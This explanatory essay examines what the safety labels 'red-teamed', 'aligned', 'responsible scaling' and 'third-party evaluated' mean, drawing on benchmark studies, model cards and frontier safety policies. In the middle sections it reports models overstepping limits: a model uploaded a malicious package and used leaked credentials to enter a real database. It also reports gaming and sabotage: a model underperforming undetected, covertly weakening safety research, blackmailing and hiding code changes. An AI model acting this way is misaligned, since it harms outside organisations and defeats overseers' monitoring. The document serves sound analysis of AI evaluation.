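Suppose a developer runs a standard set of 520 prompts against Model X once, overnight, and a program scores the responses. The developer should not say that it red-teamed the model, although the revoked executive order would probably have allowed the claim and the Forum's definition probably does too. A reader who sees "red-teamed" pictures somebody trying to get past the model's defences, and in this test nobody responded to anything the model did. Adversaries did write the prompts, but mostly with other models in mind, and the developer may since have trained Model X on them.

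A test can be automated and still count as red-teaming. In DeepMind's exercise on Gopher, the red team was a language model, and the researchers trained it on the questions that had worked so that it would write harder ones. That made the exercise adversarial in the sense that matters. The overnight run is a benchmark, and can be quite a good one, because a clean result is worth reporting for a harm as common as 1 in 100. A developer who wrote "gave no harmful response to 520 fixed prompts, each run once" instead of "red-teamed" would give the reader more information and claim less.

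In the other, harder case, eight specialists spend six weeks attacking a version of Model X from March, and the company releases a different version in June. GPT-4's outside experts also tested early versions, while safeguards were still in development. This is clearly red teaming, and testing early gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. It is less clear whether the model that customers get can be called "red-teamed".

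Whether red-teaming a model's March version tells us much about its June version depends on what the testers found. If they got dangerous knowledge out of the March version, the June version probably still has it, even with new safeguards. Finding nothing in March is much weaker evidence about June, because further training can add abilities or loosen refusals. Microsoft's experience with Bing Chat is a reason for caution. Its staff had already listed risks from the raw model, but they still found new ones when they tested the finished product.

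A developer in this position can fairly say that outside experts red-teamed Model X during development. The original claim's "before release" is true but could lead readers to assume that the experts tested the version on sale. The model card could explain in one sentence that eight specialists tested the March version, the company retrained the model's refusals in April, and it then retested the specialists' eleven worst findings on the version it released.

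## What "aligned" means in a model card

The word "aligned" describes a model itself, while "red-teamed" describes work that people did on it. "Aligned" is closer to what most readers want to know, but people in AI use it in at least four senses, and a model can fit one of them while badly failing another.

### Four senses of the word

In its weakest sense, "aligned" means that the developer has tuned the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they chose. A developer can support the claim by describing the training or by showing that people rate the answers highly. Most commercial chatbots meet this standard, including those that flatter users. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, a model tuned on their choices may learn to praise a bad business plan.

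"Aligned" can also mean that a model refuses harmful requests. The evidence for this is the share of harmful requests it refuses, preferably measured under attack, and the share of harmless requests it refuses, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Neither number measures how the model behaves once it has accepted a task. For example, a model that refuses every question about nerve agents could still delete customer records when asked to tidy a company's database.

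Many researchers call a model aligned if it does what its developer or user intends. Testers can check this with tasks where following the instruction literally would defeat its purpose, or where the quickest method is one the user obviously wouldn't want, such as switching off a security check. A model that passes may still help a user who intends to poison someone. Developers deliberately build such models, called "helpful-only" versions, without trained refusals to find out what a model could do for malicious users. Anthropic ran the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 through a simulated influence campaign, and it scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated.

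Finally, a model may count as aligned if it has no hidden aims that conflict with those of the people in charge of it. This is the hardest sense to find evidence for, because a model with a hidden aim would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Testers set up honeypots, in which the model seems to have an unobserved chance to misbehave, and use interpretability tools to look for signs of hidden aims in its internal workings. A model can be aligned in this sense and fail all the others, because a model with no aims of its own can still insult people, explain how to make poison and wipe a database.

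### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

If Model X2 scores higher than Model X on an alignment benchmark, it may be better aligned or just more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, tried to find out how often greater capability could explain such a result. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, shares its title with Scholl's post but focuses more narrowly on the presentation of capability gains as safety progress.

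They began by giving each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the set of weights that spread the models out the most:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

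Each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is

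1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If five models have the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. The paper treats anything below 0.4 as low.

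| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Good conversation, as a language model judges it | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
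| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including the two that the paper classes as alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Both measure alignment in the sense of pleasing people. More capable models tended to score higher on them and also to echo users' opinions more, so the flattery problem is not just hypothetical.

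Calibration shows how a safety score can accidentally measure capability. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Suppose Model A always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while Model B always gives 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B is overconfident but scores much better, at 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10, because it answers more questions correctly. Among the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

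The study covered only 26 models, so chance alone could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.39 in either direction. The figures for Discrim-Eval and the jailbreaks are therefore compatible with no relationship. The models also ranged from tiny to fairly large, and a benchmark that tracks capability across that range might not track it among this year's five best models. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to recheck the correlations as training methods change, and add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

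### Does it matter why a score went up?

If a benchmark tracks capability, a developer can raise its score by training a bigger model and then present the gain as a result of its safety work. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported part of a bias test as a safety metric, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous in ways that the benchmark doesn't cover, as the figure for weapons knowledge suggests.

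Some safety properties do improve with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. If a hospital's AI note-taker invents fewer drug doses because the model behind it is bigger, the patients are safer, and it doesn't matter to them whether a safety team was responsible. The study's advice to work on problems that bigger models won't fix is mainly for researchers, not hospitals.

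This reply seems right about individual properties. A developer can fairly say that Model X2 is more truthful than Model X, whatever the cause, but it can't infer from this that X2 is safer overall. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described that model as its best-aligned so far and also as the one that probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk". Both statements can be true. If a new model takes harmful unauthorized actions half as often as the old one, but each does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as great.

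*Safety Washing*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, concerns a different gap, between a model's test scores and its behaviour in use. It defines safety washing as the systematic overestimation of models' safety by current evaluation methods. It distinguishes "structural decoupling" between scores and real behaviour from ordinary distribution shift, in which a model meets different inputs in use. It also names five ways the overestimation happens and proposes an index for auditors to score. The evidence for all five comes from other researchers' published results. A benchmark could pass the 2024 study's test and still fail this one if, for example, its jailbreak scores were unrelated to capability but predicted little about real attacks. The phrase has also changed meaning since Scholl's post, because the ICML paper applies it to flawed measurement whether or not anyone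 is trying to impress.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI use the word

Anthropic's claims about alignment rely heavily on its automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator tests a model in simulated situations and the transcripts are scored from 1 to 10 on various traits. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of the same unofficial summary, gives Mythos Preview a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" in the model's card. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

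| Model | Claim | Main sense of "aligned" | Tests behind it | Could a result have counted against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Most aligned Claude so far on the audit | Mixed | Automated audit | Yes, a worse score than an earlier Claude |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than an Opus model on misaligned behaviour | Mixed | Automated audit | Yes, and it did |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Misalignment risk is "low" | Following intentions, no hidden aims | The audit, plus tests of sandbox escapes, honesty and goal-guarding | Yes, but by judgement |
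| GPT-6 Astra | World's most aligned model | Following intentions | Respect for restrictions and authorised scope | Partly, by doing worse than GPT-5.6 Sol |

Anthropic's wording for Opus 5 is modest and easy to check, at least for Anthropic, because it names the test. The worse result for Mythos 5.1 shows that audit scores can go down. It is also weak evidence that the audit measures something besides capability, since Anthropic builds its Mythos models for the hardest work and this one still did slightly worse than an Opus model. But the comparison covers only two models, so it is much weaker evidence than a repeat of the 2024 study would be.

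What Anthropic means by misaligned behaviour is less clear. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it counted both deception and cooperation with misuse as misaligned. Deception may point to hidden aims, whereas cooperation with misuse is a failure to refuse. A combined score could stay flat while one improved and the other worsened. The risk rating also does not seem to depend on a fixed score. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's risk ratings in marginal cases are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agreed that misalignment risk from the 5.2 models was low.

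OpenAI's claim is much broader. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. That is good evidence of progress on following intentions, but to support the words "the world's", OpenAI would also need to test other companies' models the same way. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which people who read only the launch post would have missed.

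The evidence about hidden aims also got weaker with Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. None of this makes the model misaligned, but the AI publication Transformer notes that OpenAI treats the model's underlying alignment as its main protection against harm and monitoring as an extra layer. Monitoring is also one of the main ways to find out whether that alignment is real, so worse monitoring weakens the evidence for it. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that the model had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

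### Four incidents that Anthropic called misaligned

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to hack a fictional target. Its prompt said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

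Anthropic had said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures. The models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet around them was simulated, so they seemed to have made an honest mistake. By September the company had tested that explanation and largely withdrawn it.

In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context, and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently tell that the evidence came from real systems, so it hadn't been fooled by a good imitation.

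In another test, researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, these signs should have made it more cautious. It said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, it stopped trying to upload the package by that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it instead. So although the model wasn't indifferent to known harm, it was willing to take a serious chance of causing harm as long as some doubt remained. Anthropic called this recklessness and described the model's habit of explaining away the evidence as biased reasoning.

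Both incidents were misalignment in the sense of failing to do what people intend, since nobody at Anthropic wanted a real company hacked. They don't show misalignment in the sense of hidden aims, because Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. Misalignment in the sense of failing to refuse was hardly at issue, because the exercise consisted of hacking. Readers of a headline saying Claude "was misaligned" could have taken it in any of these three senses.

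The assessment is a rare case of a developer using the word in a way that evidence could contradict. Anthropic named particular behaviours, considered an innocent explanation for them, and ran experiments whose results would differ depending on whether that explanation was right. TechSpot reported that, before disclosing the fourth incident, the company had also said its models were not "perfectly aligned". This conceded nothing, because nobody thinks any model is perfectly aligned. Still, Anthropic was judging its own product, and it chose what to count as misaligned after reading the transcripts. There is less evidence for the milder parts of its conclusion, such as its belief that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, than for the criticisms.

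When Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic rated its misaligned behaviour as low. As a report of the audit score, that was presumably true and still is. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no intended solution within its scope. A claim about alignment is more precise when it names the test, but then nothing the model does outside that test can prove the claim wrong.

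Anthropic has tested later models on a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. The 5.2 card also covers whether the model will publish harmful content to public package sites. Tests like these are worth adding, but they mainly catch failures that somebody has already seen. After Anthropic made progress on a well-known set of tests in which models resorted to blackmail, its researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

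Newer models also seem more likely to notice that they are in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to an actual choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it made the model behave better, the audit scores overstate how well the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. The PyPI incident suggests that such awareness can also make behaviour worse, since Mythos 5 kept justifying what it did on the grounds that none of it was real.

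## What "responsible scaling" commits a developer to

"Responsible scaling" is a promise about models that don't exist yet, whereas "red-teamed" and "aligned" describe existing models. The developer promises to have protections ready if a future model turns out to be dangerous in some specified way, and to stop if it doesn't have them.

### The original idea

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the idea of responsible scaling in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer names the test results that would mean it is unsafe to keep building more capable models. It also describes the protections it relies on, the procedures that should catch early warning signs, and how outsiders can tell whether it is keeping its commitments. If a model passes the limits and the protections can't be improved quickly enough,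 the developer should be ready to pause.

METR's main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to stop users from getting that help and thieves from copying the weights. If it couldn't stop users from getting the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

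A conditional promise to pause is attractive because people can agree on the condition even if they disagree about how likely catastrophe is, and so about whether the pause will ever come. METR also hoped that voluntary policies would give regulators tested practices to build on, though it did not expect the policies to contain the risks by themselves.

Because careful developers might slow down while careless ones raced ahead, METR suggested an exception. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

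METR acknowledged that others might mean something different by "responsible scaling". Nobody knew how strict such a policy should be, either. A commenter later wrote on the forum version of the post, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, that it had become clear nobody could write a policy that would predictably avoid being either far too aggressive or very weak.

### What makes the promise binding

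Suppose a developer promises: "We will not release Model X if three or more of ten biology undergraduates can use it to grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. An outside laboratory will run the trial, our head of safety will decide, and we will give 90 days' notice before changing this rule."

This promise has a measurable threshold, a required response, a named decision-maker, an outside check and a rule for amendment. If any one of these is missing, the developer can evade the promise. If the threshold is "significant help to novices", it can argue that the help wasn't significant. If the response is to "review our safeguards", it can review them and release the model anyway. Nobody is answerable if no decision-maker is named, and without the outside laboratory, only the developer knows how many students succeeded. If the company can change the rule immediately, it can drop the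 other four parts when they become inconvenient.

Thresholds are the hardest part to write. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested stating them as probabilities of harm before any safeguards are in place. If a company set its higher threshold at 1 in 10,000 a year, the next one down would be a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million. This would partly answer Khlaaf and West's complaint that AI developers never state an acceptable failure rate. But someone would still have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and two honest teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

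### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, a week before METR's post, and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at ASL-3 and need much stronger security. In its announcement, Anthropic said the system implicitly required it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety procedures.

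In that first version, Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when world-class red-teamers attacked it. This addresses a problem with the word "red-teamed" because the promise was about the result of the testing. Anthropic contrasted it with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

Over the next two years, Anthropic kept the central promise but changed many of the procedures around it. It gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

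| Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessment every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Three months left too little time for thorough tests |
| October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
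| October 2024 | Ability to replicate autonomously triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers further evaluation | At the level first chosen, the ability did not need ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks matter more |

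One way to tell whether Anthropic was diluting its promises or correcting ones that had proved unworkable is to ask whether an outsider could catch it breaking the new rule as easily as the old one. The six-month interval passes this test because an outsider can check a date. It also had an innocent history. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page an admission from October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some others had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right, and few companies would have volunteered them.

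The move from fixed tests to a reasoned case makes the commitment harder for outsiders to check, because they can't judge whether a case was good enough as easily as they can check whether a model failed a test the company named in advance. Anthropic's argument for the change is still good, since a test written in 2023 could easily be irrelevant to a model built in 2025, and the new rule may lead to better decisions inside the company.

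Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. Its reasoning for the change, which concerned insiders, is plausible. But a promise about future precautions matters most when it comes due, and if a company changes it just beforehand, readers can't tell whether the company learned something or ran out of time to meet the original standard.

### The 2026 rewrite

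Until February 2026, the core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was unconditional, or nearly so. The 2024 version called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks at acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that under the original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

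Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the stricter requirements in the industry list and now says of them, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also added a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and regular Risk Reports on its models.

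| Part | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Named capabilities | Named capabilities, with a numerical test for automated AI research |
| Required response | Adequate safeguards, or no training or deployment | Company plans for each threshold; delay required in two scenarios |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case leans on rivals' risks |
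| Outside check | Expert comment on assessments | Published outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Amendment | Board approval, after consulting the Trust | The same, with publication by the effective date |

(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission.)

Anthropic made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer stops and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. A lone pause might therefore raise the total risk, which is what matters to society. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

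In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz also described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The first complaint seems more serious to me, because an engineer who turned down another job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to stop can't undo that decision.

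The collective action argument predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. METR described the same problem in its 2023 post and allowed an exception on a demanding condition. A developer that kept going had to announce that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2024 version also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The rewrite made the exception the ordinary case. Under version 3.4, Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. When it relies on comparisons with rivals, it must also report how it compares with them and what it did to press for regulation. Version 3.4 keeps a fair amount of the candour METR asked for, but not the presumption that the developer will stop.

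By the definition this reference uses, the term was diluted. A developer could now train past a threshold without the protections it considers adequate for the industry, cite its competitors as the reason, and still be following its responsible scaling policy. Before February 2026, it would have had to invoke an exception. But the *document* may well have become more informative. If Anthropic would never have stopped alone, the new text corrects a misleading promise, and readers learn more from a modest promise that a company will keep than from a larger one it will drop under pressure. However, because both documents have the same title, anyone who learned what "responsible scaling" meant in 2023 will expect a pause.

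### When delay is still required

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to delay development and deployment, if necessary, in two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. As long as it keeps a significant lead, Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic must match or exceed those protections.

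Neither scenario covers the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That case worries people most and is probably also the most likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

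### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens either when models replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

"Double" here means making two normal years' progress in one. If computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years give an 81-fold gain. The pace has doubled if AI developers achieve roughly that gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

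In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, reasoning that a steady trend doesn't point to runaway acceleration. The revision made the threshold harder to cross just as the company was getting close to it. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

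Even the most precise threshold in the policy didn't settle the question, because the figure of 1.97 was just under two and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. But the threshold gave METR and Anthropic something definite to disagree about, which a phrase like "significant acceleration" would not have done.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it reworded the threshold in July to avoid ever meeting it. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, released the day before, had crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The policy sensibly allows a determination to rest on expectations, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research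 behind it is over. But forecasts are harder to check than results, and Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expected from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this point to carry out ambitious security research projects and keep central logs of all critical AI development, so that AI systems can search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and get better at attacking its own safeguards. The policy's recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it before continuing. Under that recommendation, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even state-backed teams couldn't use or steal its models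 to cause a catastrophe, which would probably take security of around level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It should be able to argue the same about malicious insiders, including its chief executive.

One of Anthropic's goals was precise enough to check. In February 2026 the company set a target date of January 1, 2027 for building an internal method for jailbreaking its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic graded the comparison itself, but readers can still see what it promised, by when, and on what evidence it claims success, which is more than most responsible scaling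 language allows.

At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. When a model advances the frontier, the company would also try out a 14-day wait before using it in research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

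Defenders of the rewrite can fairly point to these real sacrifices, since the company slowed down without a general duty to stop. But Amodei presented the steps as voluntary, so they are evidence more about Anthropic's current management than about its policy. They are also much smaller than the pause METR described. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies should slow down enough to be safe. Anthropic plans another policy, on the pace of research itself, by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

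### How the idea spread

Frontier safety frameworks became normal in the industry after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This is close to METR's idea, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody had the power to enforce them.

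Most of the signatories avoided the name "responsible scaling". OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Their contents differed a good deal in the versions that companies published in 2025:

- OpenAI defined "High" and "Critical" capabilities in words. A model with High capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needed them during development as well. Company leaders decided, on the advice of an internal safety group. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but undertook to say so publicly.
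- Google DeepMind tied its precautions to "critical capability levels". It warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. If so, and if it couldn't reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing the model.
- xAI used a number. Its model was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons.
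- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed developer, drew yellow and red lines with the consultancy Concordia AI. Crossing a red line called for suspending development or deployment.

xAI's threshold was the easiest to measure, and perhaps the least informative. It counted refusals, so a model could pass it while knowing everything a weapon-maker needs. Meta's response was stricter than OpenAI's on paper, but "uniquely enable" is a demanding condition, since a second model with the same ability might mean that neither was unique. None of the five gave an outsider a veto over a release, or over changes to the framework.

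METR keeps an index of these documents, and warns in *Published company policies* that listing one is not an endorsement of its substance. In 2024 three researchers at GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, proposed grading the documents from A to F on each of seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. In 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best practice from all twelve would have reached only 52%. The most common gaps included a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear threshold for pausing development, which gave the original idea its force.

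The scores are low partly because SaferAI compared young policies with practices in industries that have decades of accident data. The graders also had to judge how well vague text met each criterion. Because they were grading documents, a developer could raise its score by promising a pause it has no intention of making, while one that honestly said it wouldn't pause alone would lose points. Scores like these are most useful for finding which parts a framework lacks.

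### From promise to legal duty

METR hoped voluntary policies would serve as practice for regulation, and to some extent they have. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish, and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and protects its model weights. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also bans certain false statements, and the state's attorney general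 can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own published framework risked embarrassment, but a large developer that does so now may be breaking the law.

But SB 53 largely lets the developer decide what to promise. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how likely such an incident must be before a company has to act, which tests to run, or when to stop. If the developer of Model X wrote that it would "convene a senior review" whenever most of its undergraduates grew the virus, it could hold the review, release the model, and comply. It could also replace a strict threshold with a loose one, as long as it published the change and its justification.

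The duty also applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, which may not be its best-known one. In a footnote to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A customer who wants to know which of Anthropic's promises California can enforce should therefore start with those frameworks, not the Responsible Scaling Policy.

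## What "third-party evaluated" means

"Third-party evaluated" should be the most useful of the common safety labels, because it means someone other than the developer has checked. Its usefulness depends on who checked, what they looked at, and whether they could report what they found.

International standards for testing and certification classify assessors by their stake in a product. The first party supplies the product, a second party has an interest in it as a user, and a third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. The developer's own staff are the first party when they test Model X. A hospital that tests Model X before buying a note-taker built on it is a second party, and may be the strictest assessor because its patients are at risk. A university laboratory that neither sells nor uses the model is a third party.

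AI developers tend to call anyone outside the company a third party. But a freelancer who runs the developer's tests on the developer's instructions is in effect temporary staff. Government testers are harder to classify. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator. It argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. CAISI also belongs to a government that buys AI systems, so by the strict definition it is closer to a second party. This doesn't necessarily make its results less reliable, since a government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to search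 thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

### Four kinds of assessment

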